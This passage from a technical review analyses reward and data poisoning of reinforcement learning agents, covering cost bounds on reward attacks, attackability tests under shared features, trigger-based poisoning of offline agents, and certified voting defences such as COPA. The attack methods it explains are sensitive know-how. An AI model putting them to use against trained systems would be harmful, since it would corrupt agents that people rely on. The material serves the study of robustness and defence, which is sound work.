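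Averaging over training is also less informative for agents, because their preferences change so often. Schaul and colleagues calculate that a typical DQN agent changes its preferred action about a million times in each state during training. They also trained a classifier on images of handwritten digits, and its label for an average image changed about ten times. An agent's training history may therefore resemble the noisy histories on TinyImageNet more than those on CIFAR-10. Researchers could average only over the later part of training, but no one has shown that this would predict resistance to poisoning.

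The clean classifiers all learned from the same images, but online agents gather their own data, which is another source of disagreement among them. Agents that learn from a stored dataset are much more like the classifiers, so it would make sense to try these measures on them first.

Finally, the classifier study covers only how difficult an attack is, since it counts every wrong label equally. To conclude that important choices are hard to change, one would need to show that the action gap correlates with agreement and that agreement correlates with difficulty. Two moderate correlations would not be enough, because if both were 0.5, the correlation between the action gap and difficulty could be anything from −0.5 to 1. For some agents, the action gap may also not correlate with agreement. In Shen and colleagues' language-model agents, the states where the choice mattered most tended to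 have higher entropy, so separately trained models might agree less there.

### Poisoning experiments that compare parts of the data

No published study appears to have attacked many states of one game and compared how hard they were to poison. The nearest experiments vary which training data the attacker changes. *CS-GBA* (2026) plants a trigger in agents that learn from stored data. It ranks the recorded transitions by temporal-difference error, the difference between the value the agent predicted and the value implied by the reward and the next state. Poisoning the top 5% usually did more damage than poisoning the next 5%. Poisoning the top 10% often did the most damage when the trigger was present, but in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it could also ruin the agent's normal behaviour, which would reveal the attack.

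*Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same error to decide how much to change each sample. An agent trained on clean data to control a simulated two-legged walker had a return of 3,718. The return fell to 3,152 with random noise, 2,129 when the attacker made deliberate changes to a random subset, 929 when the attacker chose samples greedily with a fixed limit on each, and 681 when the attacker distributed the total budget in proportion to the error. This is strong evidence that changing some training samples can lower the return more than changing others. But the attacker was trying to lower the return in general, so the result does not show which states' actions are hard to change.

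*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) compares whole learning problems, separating those that an attacker can poison through the rewards from those that resist.

A sweep over states would take a lot of computing time but would be feasible. Eaton and colleagues needed about 2.5 hours to train one Atari agent. Training 59 clean agents to measure agreement would therefore take about 150 hours. Attacking 100 states, with three target actions per state and training eight agents per attack, would take another 6,000 hours, plus the time needed to compute the poison.

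## How differences in action value set the cost of poisoning rewards

If an attacker changes rewards instead of pixels, the total change has to exceed the difference between the action values. In NEAR, "left" is worth 0.90 and "stay" is worth 0.10, a difference of 0.80. The attacker can make "stay" the best action by raising its reward and lowering the reward for "left" by just over 0.40 each. In FAR, the difference is only 0.01, so two changes of just over 0.005 are enough.

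These gaps also measure the harm that the planted mistakes do, so more harmful mistakes are harder to plant with this kind of attack. How much harder depends on what the poisoning budget limits. If it limits the sum of all changes, the attacker uses about the same amount of the budget per unit of harm in both states. If it limits the size of each change to 0.01, the attacker can plant any number of mistakes like the one in FAR but none like the one in NEAR.

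The calculation is simple because the agent never returns to either state and the attacker changes only the rewards for these two actions. In most environments, changing the agent's action in one state also changes the values of other states.

### The target policy and its neighbours

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) calculates the cost of an attack in which the attacker chooses a target policy, meaning an action for every state. In the main analysis, the agent knows the poisoned rewards and the transition probabilities, and computes the best policy exactly. It maximises its average reward per step instead of a discounted return, and it keeps returning to every state whatever policy it follows. The attack succeeds if the target policy's average reward exceeds that of every other policy by a margin of at least ε.

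With ten states and three actions, a direct check would have to compare the target policy with 59,048 others. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that it is enough to check the target policy's neighbours, which differ from it in exactly one state. In this example there are twenty neighbours.

The proof starts from the standard fact that if no change to a policy in a single state raises its average reward, no combination of changes does. A target policy that beats all its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in one state, is therefore the best policy overall. If a policy differs from the target in several states, switching to the target action in at least one of them does not lower the average reward. Repeating such switches until only one difference is left produces a neighbour that is at least as good as the original policy. Every neighbour falls short of the target policy by at least ε,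 so the original policy does too.

The attacker can therefore work out how far each neighbour has to fall. For the neighbour that takes action a in state s, Rakhsha and colleagues define

χ(s, a) = max(0, (ρ′ − ρ + ε) / μ′(s))

Here ρ is the average reward of the target policy, ρ′ is that of the neighbour, and μ′(s) is the share of time the neighbour spends in s. The numerator is how much the neighbour's average reward must fall. Lowering the reward for a in s by 1 reduces that average by μ′(s), because the neighbour collects this reward only when it is in s. Dividing the numerator by μ′(s) therefore gives the necessary reduction in that reward. The target policy's average reward stays the same, since it never takes a in s.

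With no margin, χ has a simpler form. Rakhsha and colleagues use the identity

ρ′ − ρ = μ′(s) × (Q(s, a) − V(s))

where V(s) is the value of the target policy's own action in s. Both values assume that the agent follows the target policy afterwards. If ε = 0, the visiting share cancels, leaving

χ(s, a) = max(0, Q(s, a) − V(s))

The advantage of action a is the difference Q(s, a) − V(s). If the target action in NEAR is "stay", "left" has an advantage of 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. "Right" is worth 0.05, less than "stay", so the attacker can ignore it.

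### Upper and lower bounds on the cost

The main theorem on reward poisoning puts the cost between two bounds:

(α/2) × largest χ ≤ cost ≤ combined size of all χ

The cost may be the sum of all changes to the rewards, the largest single change, or a measure in between. If it is the largest change, the upper bound is the largest χ. This bound comes from an attack that lowers the reward for each non-target action in each state by χ(s, a) and leaves the rewards for target actions unchanged. In NEAR, the attack lowers the reward for "left" by 0.80. Splitting the change between "left" and "stay" halves the largest change but not the sum.

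The lower bound holds for every possible attack. It depends on α, the smallest overlap in next states between any two state-action pairs in the environment. The overlap is 1 if both pairs lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, and 0 if they have no possible next state in common.

The overlap matters because the attacker can also change later rewards. If left and "stay" lead to different situations for the next 50 steps, the attacker can lower each reward after left by 0.008 and raise each reward after "stay" by 0.008, which also closes a gap of 0.80. If both actions soon lead to the same states, changes to later rewards affect both equally and don't narrow the gap.

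The two bounds can be far apart. Rakhsha and colleagues tested their attacks in a small environment with four states, where an action works as intended 90% of the time and otherwise sends the agent to a random state. This gives α = 0.1, so the lower bound on the largest change is a twentieth of the upper bound. In a deterministic game, where two actions can always lead to different screens, α is 0 and the lower bound is uninformative.

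*Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) proves a bound for agents that discount later rewards, and this bound remains useful when α is 0. If the attacker changes only rewards, at least one change must be as large as (1 − γ)/2 times the largest advantage. At γ = 0.99 and an advantage of 0.80, the attacker must change at least one reward by 0.004 or more. The smallest change that suffices grows with the largest advantage the attacker must cancel, but the bounds can rank two attacks with certainty only if their advantages differ enormously.

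An attacker who can change the transition probabilities but not the rewards may have no attack that works. For instance, if every action in every state gives the same reward, no change to the transitions can make one policy better than another. In the four-state environment, the researchers always found a reward attack for margins up to 1, but found no transition attack for margins above 0.85.

### What a single planted mistake costs

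A single planted mistake corresponds to a target policy that matches the clean agent's policy in every state but one. The advantage that the attacker has to cancel in that state can still differ from the clean agent's action gap, because the advantage assumes that the agent keeps making the mistake. Applying the identity above once to each policy gives the relationship between them:

advantage to cancel = loss from one mistake × (time in s under the target policy / time in s under the clean policy)

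The loss from one mistake is calculated from the clean agent's action values. If the target action is the clean agent's second choice, this loss is the action gap.

Suppose the agent with an endless supply of cake has an action gap of 0.10 between abstaining and eating, and an attacker wants it to eat at every opportunity. At γ = 0.99, an agent that always eats spends only about 2% as much discounted time with the cake as one that abstains, because it soon ends up in the bad state for good. The attacker therefore has to cancel an advantage of only about 0.002, which is 2% of the gap. Lowering the reward for abstaining by slightly more than this is enough, because an agent that always abstains incurs the penalty at every step and loses about 0.20 in total. Always eating also lowers the agent's real return by about 0.20, a hundred times the change the attacker made to the reward.

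The ratio can also exceed 1. For example, a clean agent at the end of a corridor might walk away and never come back, while the attacker wants the poisoned agent to keep walking into the wall. At γ = 0.9, the poisoned agent spends ten times as much discounted time there, so the advantage is ten times the loss from walking into the wall once. Agreement among clean agents at best indicates the clean action gap, so it would not reveal either effect.

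The attacker may also have to cancel advantages in other states. Suppose the agent can move either to NEAR, worth 0.90, or to another position, worth 0.70. An agent trained on unpoisoned rewards chooses NEAR. If the attacker lowers the reward for "left" in NEAR until "stay" is best, NEAR is worth only 0.10, and the agent learns to avoid it. To get the agent to NEAR, the attacker also has to cancel the other position's advantage of 0.60.

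Raising the reward for "stay" by 0.80 instead keeps the apparent value of NEAR at 0.90, so the agent still goes there. But the attacker then has to change the reward on every visit. An attacker who lowers the reward for "left" has to change it only when the agent tries "left", which happens less and less often. For this reason, Rakhsha and colleagues leave the rewards for target actions unchanged when they attack an agent that learns online. In their simulations, the average cost per step of this attack fell towards zero. When they also changed the rewards for target actions, the total cost grew in proportion to time.

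### Why a margin makes rare states more expensive

If the attacker requires a margin, the identity gives

χ(s, a) = max(0, Q(s, a) − V(s) + ε/μ′(s))

With ε = 0.01, the margin adds 0.02 to the cost in a state where the neighbour spends half its time, and 10 in a state where it spends one step in a thousand. The margin applies to the average reward per step, so a mistake that the agent can make only once in a thousand steps has to lose a lot of reward to lower that average by 0.01.

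The margin also has to hold in states where the attacker wants no change. If the target action in a rarely visited state is "left", and its value is already 0.01 higher than any other action's, the attacker may still have to widen that gap.

An emergency that hardly ever comes up could therefore be the state where poisoning requires the largest change to the rewards, even if little depends on the choice there. This is because the margin is defined in terms of average reward, and a margin on the action values in each state would not have the same effect. The attacker can make ε as small as they like if the victim computes the best policy exactly, but an agent that learns from experience needs a noticeable difference. Rakhsha and colleagues' bound on how often such an agent departs from the target policy is proportional to 1/ε, with the other quantities fixed.

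### Limits on each change to a reward

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) examines what an attacker can achieve if it can change each reward by at most Δ. The victim uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state. The attacker can choose target actions for a few states and ignore the other states.

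If every reward changes by at most Δ, the agent's estimates eventually stay within Δ/(1 − γ) of the true values. The difference between two action values can then change by at most twice that amount. To reverse a difference g between the best action and the target action in some state, the attacker needs at least

Δ = (1 − γ)g/2

Below this limit, the attack cannot succeed permanently. Zhang and colleagues also construct an attack that works whenever Δ exceeds

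Δ = (1 + γ)g/2

If there are several target states, both thresholds use the largest difference among them. The attack's poisoned rewards raise the value of the target action by Δ/(1 + γ) and lower the values of the other actions by the same amount. The differences come from the best policy in the clean environment, unlike Rakhsha and colleagues' advantages.

The table shows both thresholds for a single target state at γ = 0.99, with the action values of FAR and NEAR.

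| Attack | Impossible below | Possible above |
|---|---|---|
| "Stay" in FAR | 0.00005 | 0.00995 |
| "Stay" in NEAR | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Both thresholds are 80 times higher for NEAR because its gap is 80 times larger. But the theorems don't determine whether an attack is possible in the wide range between the two thresholds. No value of Δ guarantees both that the attack on FAR is possible and that the attack on NEAR is impossible.

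A third threshold applies to the whole policy. If Δ is less than (1 − γ)/2 times the smallest action gap in any state, the agent eventually learns the best policy despite the attack. A single state with a small gap, like FAR, makes this threshold very low, and two buttons with the same effect make it zero.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the thresholds with five positions in a line. The agent receives a reward of −0.1 for each move and 1 for reaching the right-hand end. The attacker wants it to walk into the wall at the left-hand end. The attack is impossible with a limit below 0.0069 and possible with one above 0.132. In their experiments, attacks also worked at a limit of 0.1, so the upper threshold is higher than necessary.

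Loosening the limit Δ mainly made the attacks faster. With Δ = 0.2, the constructed attack left the agent's policy off target for about 9,430 of 100,000 steps. With Δ = 1, an attack that adapted to the agent's current estimates needed about 30 steps, and a version improved with reinforcement learning needed 13. The adaptive attacks lost this speed advantage at Δ = 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that the best action has a much higher value than the others. This would help only if the limit on how much an attacker can change rewards stays the same. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the gaps between action values ten times larger, but an attacker who can change rewards by a fixed percentage can then make changes ten times larger too.

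### When actions share features

If an agent stores its action values in a table, an attacker can change the value of one action without directly affecting the others. Many agents instead describe actions with numbers called features, which several actions share, and estimate each action's value as a weighted sum of its features. The attacker may then be unable to make the agent choose a particular action, however small the gap between its value and that of the best action.

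Suppose an agent represents its three actions by how far they move the paddle, with −1 for left, 0 for "stay" and 1 for right. It estimates the value of an action as b + w × movement, and learns b and w. "Stay" is worth b, while left and right are worth b − w and b + w. Either left or right is always worth at least b, so no change to the rewards can make the agent rate "stay" strictly the best.

*When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) gives a case where an attack is possible but requires a large total change to the rewards. The paper studies bandits, which are problems with a single state. The agent has three actions, each with two features, and the true weights are (1, 1).

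| Action | Features | True average reward |
|---|---|---|
| A (target) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| B | (1, 2) | 3 |
| C | (−1, 2) | 1 |

The attacker wants the agent to choose A nearly always, while the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If the attack succeeds, the agent will see many rewards for A, nearly all of them unchanged, and learn that the second weight is about 1. If the first weight is w, B then appears to be worth w + 2 and C appears to be worth 2 − w. These values average 2, so at least one of B and C looks better than A, and the agent will not keep choosing A.

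Without C, the attacker could make the first weight look like −2. B would then appear to be worth 0, and the agent would choose A even though the true gap is 2. With C, the attack fails even if the gap is tiny. The same argument applies if the true weights are (0, 0.01), where A is worth 0.01 and B and C are each worth 0.02.

An attacker who changed the reward in every round could still succeed. In the original example, changing the reward for A from 1 to −1 and the rewards for B and C to −2 would make A the best action. But the attacker would have to change the reward by 2 every time the agent chose A, for as long as the agent kept learning.

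### A test for whether rewards can be poisoned cheaply

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* extends this result to problems with many states, assuming that the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features. An agent has a no-regret guarantee if its average shortfall from the best policy is sure to shrink towards zero over time. An environment is attackable for a given target policy if the attacker can make any such agent follow this policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, while the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

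To test this, the attacker looks for alternative reward weights that satisfy three conditions:

1. In every state that the target policy visits, the target action is worth at least ε more than any other action.
2. The rewards for target actions in those states stay the same.
3. The weights stay within a fixed size, √d for d features.

The test finds the largest ε for which such weights exist. This is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve efficiently when there are finitely many states and actions. The environment is attackable if this ε is positive and, in the paper's terms, intrinsically robust if it is zero or negative.

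If ε is positive, the attacker gives the agent the alternative rewards whenever the agent departs from the target policy. Each departure then looks like a loss of at least ε, so the number of departures is at most the agent's total regret divided by ε. The attacker changes rewards only at these departures, which become rarer over time.

The proof for negative ε uses the same reasoning as the three-action example. If the agent nearly always follows the target policy, it sees mostly true rewards for the target actions. These rewards determine its estimates for every action whose features are a combination of the target actions' features. The paper shows that LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm with no special defences, resists every small attack when ε is negative.

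Intrinsic robustness therefore means that the cost of an attack grows at least in proportion to the number of episodes. An attack is still possible, and many poisoning budgets allow for this growth. For example, an attacker who may change 1% of all rewards can make more changes as the dataset gets larger.

The sign of ε also doesn't measure how much the choice of action matters. When each state-action pair has its own feature, closing a gap of 0.80 takes larger reward changes than closing a gap of 0.01, but both attacks can succeed with little reward change in the long run if the attacker is allowed to make large enough changes. When pairs share features, either attack may be impossible without a lot of reward change in the long run.

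Shared features can also make a state harder to attack when it resembles another state. Suppose the attacker wants "stay" in NEAR but wants the agent to keep choosing left in a similar state, so that it still plays well. To simplify, suppose both choices affect only the next reward. In each state, subtract the features of "stay" from those of left, and suppose the two resulting vectors are only 0.01 apart. For the target action to lead by 0.1 in both states, the weight vector needs a length of at least 0.2/0.01 = 20. With ten features, its length can be at most √10, or about 3.2, so the attack fails. The attacker could plant "stay" in both states instead, but this would do more damage and be easier to notice. The example supports the idea that similar states can make an agent's choice harder to change, although the protection here comes from the similarity and not from how much depends on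 either choice.

### Testing the prediction on simulated control tasks

Most interesting environments are not linear in any obvious set of features, so the researchers used a neural network to learn features for four tasks, treated each task as linear in those features, and applied the test. The attacker wanted the simulated cheetah in Half-Cheetah to run backwards, the car in Mountain Car to climb the wrong hill, and the agent in Pendulum to hold the pendulum out sideways instead of upright. The fourth task, Frozen Lake, is a small grid that the agent has to cross.

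Because training involves chance, the same task sometimes produced features that tested as attackable and sometimes ones that tested as robust. For each task, the researchers collected 100 sets of features of each kind and ran a white-box attack on each set for up to 20,000 episodes. They then checked whether the attacker's changes tapered off and whether the agent learned the target behaviour. The table shows how often the outcome matched the prediction.

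| Task | Attackable: changes tapered off | Attackable: target behaviour learned | Robust: changes didn't taper off | Robust: target behaviour not learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Mountain Car | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The results for attackable cases are strong evidence, because the attack did what the theory predicted almost every time. The evidence for robustness is weaker, because the attack uses the reward weights that the test finds. When the test finds none with a positive ε, this attack could fail even if a different one would succeed.

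How the researchers collected the features may also have influenced the result. They stopped training early and tuned settings by hand to get enough features of each kind. Some of the features that tested as robust may simply have been poor, and an agent that relies on poor features may fail to learn a difficult behaviour with or without an attack. In Frozen Lake, the attack counted as a success if the agent didn't reach its original goal, so an agent that had learned nothing would also have met the criterion.

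The same task can receive both labels, so "robust" describes the combination of the task, the target policy and the learned features. Using the test as a safety check therefore requires knowing which features the agent will learn.

The test is also sensitive to errors in the features, which a neural network has to learn. In artificial linear environments, adding even a little random noise to the features often changed the sign of ε, while noise in the transition probabilities never did. Noise in the reward weights almost never changed the sign when ε was clearly positive or negative, but when ε was within 0.1 of zero, accuracy fell from 98% without noise to 60% at the highest noise level.

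An attacker who doesn't know the environment in advance can estimate it instead. The paper proves that the total cost then grows roughly as T^(3/4) under several further conditions, where T is the number of episodes. Ignoring constant factors, the cost per episode halves each time the number of episodes grows sixteenfold.

### Attacks through another agent

Some attackers can't change the rewards but control another agent that the victim trains with. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple game to show how this limits an attack. The other agent chooses a or b. The victim earns 1 for making the same choice, 0 for making the other choice, and r for doing nothing, where r is between 0 and 1. Normally the other agent always chooses a, so the victim learns to choose a too.

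The attacker wants the victim to do nothing. If the other agent chooses a with probability p, the victim can expect p from choosing a and 1 − p from choosing b. One of these is always at least 0.5, so the attack can succeed only if r, the reward for doing nothing, is above 0.5 and the other agent acts randomly. If r is 0.6, the gap that the attacker has to close is 0.4, and it is enough for the other agent to choose a and b equally often. If r is 0.4, the gap is 0.6 and nothing the other agent does will work. In either case, an attacker who could change the rewards would only have to raise r above 1.

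In larger problems, even finding out whether an attack exists is NP-hard. Mohammadi and colleagues prove this by showing that a general method for answering the question would also solve 3-SAT, an NP-hard logic problem. But if the attacker can change rewards without limit, an attack always exists in the tabular environments they study.

The difficulty arises because the other agent's policy changes both what the victim earns in each state and how often the victim reaches that state, so the attacker cannot adjust one state at a time. Mohammadi and colleagues also derive upper and lower bounds on the cost when an attack exists, though proving the upper bound requires a new method.

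### Pixel changes and limited training data

None of these results applies to Foley and colleagues' attacks, which changed pixels rather than rewards. A limit on how much a colour value may change cannot be converted into units of reward, so a gap of 0.80 does not set a minimum number of pixels or observations an attacker must alter. The thresholds also do not apply to a state with an added trigger, which the agent may treat as a different state.

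The theorems also assume an agent that computes the best policy exactly, tries every action repeatedly, or has a proven guarantee on its regret. A neural network trained on limited data meets none of these conditions. Its errors may already lead it to choose "stay" in FAR, which would make an attack unnecessary.

Limited data can also make an attack harder. An agent that acts randomly on 1% of its visits to NEAR will choose "stay" about once in 300 visits, since only a third of its random actions are "stay". Raising the reward for "stay" has no effect until the agent tries it. Lowering the reward for "left" works sooner because the agent receives that reward on almost every visit, but it may also teach the agent to avoid NEAR.

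The results on shared features come closest to describing a neural network, whose last layer often computes a weighted sum of features. But the earlier layers keep changing those features during training, and poisoned rewards can influence how they change. A network that at first can't separate "stay" from the average of left and right may learn to, and would then lose the protection that fixed features gave.

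## Guarantees from voting among separately trained agents

A guarantee based on voting comes from counting how many agents an attacker can affect, so unlike the theorems on reward poisoning, it does not depend on how the agents learn. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to agents that learn from stored trajectories, adapting a defence for classifiers from *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020).

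### Why one changed trajectory moves so few votes

COPA builds its policy in three steps:

1. Split the stored trajectories into parts, for example 50. For Atari games, the program adds up all the pixel values in a trajectory, divides the sum by 50 and uses the remainder to pick the part.
2. Train one agent on each part, separately but with the same algorithm.
3. In each state, collect every agent's preferred action and take the one with the most votes. A fixed order of the actions settles ties.

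The rule in step 1 is a hash function, which assigns each trajectory to a part using only that trajectory's contents. If an attacker adds or removes a trajectory, all the others stay in the same parts, so only one agent can change and at most one vote changes in any state. A rule based on position in the list would not work, because inserting one trajectory at the top would shift all the others and could change all 50 agents.

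The contents of the added trajectory don't matter. Even an invented game with enormous rewards reaches only one agent.

Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, a removal and an addition. Altering a single pixel also counts as a replacement, because it changes the sum and can move the trajectory to another part. The old part then loses a trajectory and the new part gains a corrupted one, so the two agents trained on those parts may change.

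### How many changes a state tolerates

An altered agent can take one vote from the winning action and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the vote margin by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the number of changes the state tolerates is

(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 0 if ties favour the winner and 1 if they favour the runner-up. With 45 votes to 5, twenty changes can at worst produce a 25–25 tie, which the original action wins if ties favour it.

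| Votes | Changes tolerated, ties favour the winner | Changes tolerated, ties favour the runner-up | Replacements tolerated, ties favour the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 0 | 25 | 24 | 12 |
| 45 to 5 | 20 | 19 | 10 |
| 26 to 24 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Wu and colleagues prove that no larger number would be safe for every training algorithm. Their proof uses an artificial learner that finds the most similar stored state and copies the action with the highest reward there. One added trajectory with a huge reward is enough to change such an agent's action. An ordinary agent trained on thousands of trajectories is probably much harder to influence, so real attacks may need far more changes than the formula suggests.

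The vote margin also depends on how the losing votes are divided, so two states with the same level of agreement can tolerate different numbers of changes. Suppose 30 of 50 agents (60%) prefer "left". If the other 20 all prefer "stay", the state tolerates 5 changes. If they split evenly over ten other actions, it tolerates 14.

Forcing a particular target action can take more changes than the formula gives. In an example from Wu and colleagues, three actions have 10, 9 and 1 votes, and ties favour the earlier action. One change makes the second action win. Five changes could put the third action ahead of the first, but the second would still have 9 votes. The third action needs seven changes to beat both.

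### Adding up votes over several steps

Wu and colleagues also tried counting votes from the last few time steps together. In their example, six agents choose between two actions. The vote in the current state is 3–3, so it tolerates no changes. Over the last seven states, the first action has 36 votes and the second has 6, a margin of 30. If an attacker switches all 7 votes of an agent that always chose the first action, the margin narrows by 14. Switching two such agents narrows it by 28, so the policy tolerates two changes.

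This helps only if the right action stays the same from one step to the next. Suppose 48 of 50 agents choose "stay" for three steps while the ball is far away, and the other two choose "left". At the fourth step the ball arrives and all 50 choose "left". Adding the votes from all four steps gives "stay" 144 and "left" 56, so the paddle doesn't move. The policy would choose the same wrong action in this state even after 14 changes.

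A more flexible version picks the number of steps, up to five, that gives the largest average vote margin. It would choose left in this example, because the latest vote is unanimous.

### Results in three environments

Wu and colleagues tested the method in Breakout, Freeway (an Atari game about crossing a busy road), and Highway (a driving simulation). They trained agents with DQN and with two variants, QR-DQN and C51, that learn the whole distribution of returns instead of only its average. The table shows how many changes an average state tolerated with 50 agents.

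| Environment | Algorithm | Latest step only | Last four steps | Flexible, up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | DQN | 16.8 | 17.2 | 16.9 |
| Freeway | QR-DQN | 16.8 | 17.3 | 17.0 |
| Freeway | C51 | 16.8 | 17.1 | 17.6 |
| Breakout | DQN | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Breakout | QR-DQN | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Breakout | C51 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Highway | DQN | 7.2 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Highway | QR-DQN | 6.5 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
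| Highway | C51 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |

The environment affects the tolerance far more than the algorithm or the way of counting does. If only two actions get votes, a tolerance of 17 corresponds to a vote of about 42 to 8, and a tolerance of 2 to about 27 to 23.

Adding up votes over time raised the tolerance slightly in Freeway, where the right action is usually to keep moving forward. With 50 agents, it didn't help in Breakout or Highway, where the right action changes often. With 30 agents, four-step voting raised the tolerance in Breakout for two of the three algorithms, but only by about 0.2 to 0.3.

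The effect on play was much larger. The next table shows the average total reward with DQN over 20 runs, each limited to 1,000 steps in the Atari games and 30 steps in Highway.

| Environment | One agent trained on all the data | Latest step only | Last four steps | Flexible, up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 11.9 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 | 13.4 | 22.5 |

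In Highway, the policy that counted only the latest votes changed its action on 56% of steps, compared with 26% for the four-step version. A driver that can't react to the cars around it loses reward, no matter how hard its votes are to poison.

### Are important states easier or harder to poison?

Wu and colleagues introduced voting over time because they expected the most important states to be the easiest to poison. They argue that the vote margin is smaller in these "bottleneck states", such as when the ball is close to the paddle in Pong, so an attacker needs fewer changes. Foley and colleagues expected the opposite, that agents would agree in important states and be harder to poison there.

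Both could be right, because they describe different agents. Each of Foley and colleagues' clean agents was fully trained. Each of COPA's agents learns from about 2% of the stored trajectories and may not have learned the right action in the states where the choice of action matters.

Noisier estimates alone would not make important states the weakest, though. In the simple model of estimation errors used earlier to relate agreement to the action gap, cutting the data to a fiftieth would make the errors about seven times larger. About 79% of agents would still prefer left to "stay" in NEAR, compared with about 50% in FAR. For NEAR to have the smaller vote margin, the correct action would have to be especially hard to learn there. For example, 28 of the 50 agents might have learned to move the paddle when the ball arrives while 22 still keep it where it is, and 48 might agree on an easy habit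 in the rest of the game. The important state would then tolerate 3 changes and each ordinary state 23.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. If a learner needs n clean examples to get an input right, and the dataset has N examples, voting among the most data-efficient learners tolerates a number of poisoned examples roughly proportional to N/n. If one state takes ten times as many examples to learn as another, the vote there tolerates about a tenth as many poisoned ones. The importance of the choice does not directly affect this number, though important choices may be harder to learn or rarer in the data.

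An attack on rare behaviour fits this account. In *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou et al. (2025) poisoned rare multi-step patterns in stored data. Changing 1% of the dataset could reduce the agent's performance by 90%. But they aimed to lower overall performance, so this doesn't show that a chosen action is easier to force in an important state.

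COPA's evidence for the claim about bottleneck states is weak, consisting of the Pong example and the invented vote among six agents. When Wu and colleagues discuss that vote, they also describe bottleneck states as those where the agents disagree, which makes a small vote margin part of the definition. They suggest that such states may be intrinsically difficult, but they don't measure how much the return depends on the action chosen in any state.

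They also point out that Breakout has clear bottlenecks, such as the moment when the ball nears the paddle, while Freeway has very few. These bottlenecks could explain the lower tolerances in Breakout, but so could the long periods when the ball is moving away from the paddle, when agents may split their votes because the choice hardly matters. An average over all time steps cannot distinguish between these explanations.

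*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) claims the reverse, that the states with the highest tolerances, where agents strongly prefer certain actions, typically occur "during critical moments". The paper doesn't measure the importance of those states either, so its claim is no better supported than the one it contradicts.

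When they reran COPA on a different Breakout dataset, the voting policy scored 326 and tolerated 6.6 changes on average, compared with 60 and 2.1 in the original experiment. Better agents therefore seem to agree more in Breakout, as one would expect if many of the original agents hadn't learned what to do. This is only suggestive, because the datasets and episode lengths also differ.

The question would be fairly easy to settle, because it requires no poisoning. Someone could train COPA's 50 agents, record the vote margin at many moments in a game, then force the runner-up action at each one and measure the loss. If Wu and colleagues are right, the losses should be largest where the vote margins are smallest.

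### What the guarantee covers

The voting policy is guaranteed to take the same action in a state as it would have without the attack, whether or not that action is good. The guarantee doesn't cover any of the 50 agents individually or a single agent trained on all the data, and it fails if the attacker can modify the training algorithm.

A defender can use the guarantee without a clean dataset, because the argument also works starting from data that may be poisoned. If agents trained on the suspect data vote 45–5 and the attacker made at most 20 changes, agents trained on the original data would have chosen the same action. The defender still has to assume a limit on the number of changes.

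*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting also protects against attacks with a trigger, as long as the trigger wouldn't work without poisoned training data. For a watermarked screen, the tolerance depends on the agents' votes on that screen with the watermark in place. If the watermark confuses cleanly trained agents, the vote may be close or wrong even without poisoning.

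The poisoning budget counts changed trajectories regardless of how much each one changes, unlike a limit on pixel changes. A completely rewritten game counts the same as a game with one altered pixel, so an attacker who alters one pixel in every trajectory exceeds every possible tolerance. Even a unanimous vote of 50 agents tolerates only 25 changes, which is 0.02% of the 121,892 trajectories in the Freeway dataset and 0.01% of the 209,049 in the Breakout dataset. Using more agents raises the tolerance but leaves each agent with less training data. Going from 30 to 50 DQN agents raised the average tolerance in Freeway from 9.9 to 16.8.

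Voting also requires much more computation than using a single agent. In the Atari experiments, each agent trained for as many steps as a single agent would on the full dataset, so training 50 agents took about 50 times the computation. Running the flexible voting policy took 79 seconds per episode in Freeway, compared with 2.5 for one agent, and 108 seconds in Breakout, compared with 2.0.

COPA can also calculate a lower bound on the total reward an agent earns after an attack. For a given number of changes, a search program works out which actions an attacker could force in each state, follows every resulting path through the game and reports the lowest total reward it finds. This bound is pessimistic because it assumes the attacker can make the full number of changes afresh for each state. The number of paths also grows so fast that Wu and colleagues had to stop after 400 steps in Freeway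 and 75 in Breakout, when the unpoisoned DQN policy had scored only 4 and 2 points, respectively. The search also requires a deterministic environment.

### Limiting each trajectory's influence with noise

Liu and colleagues' defence keeps the vote but doesn't depend on splitting up the data. It uses differential privacy, which was designed to stop a trained model from revealing any single record in its training data. During training, the defence caps how far any one trajectory can move the network's weights, then adds random noise to each update. As a result, changing a few trajectories can only slightly alter the probability of any training result.

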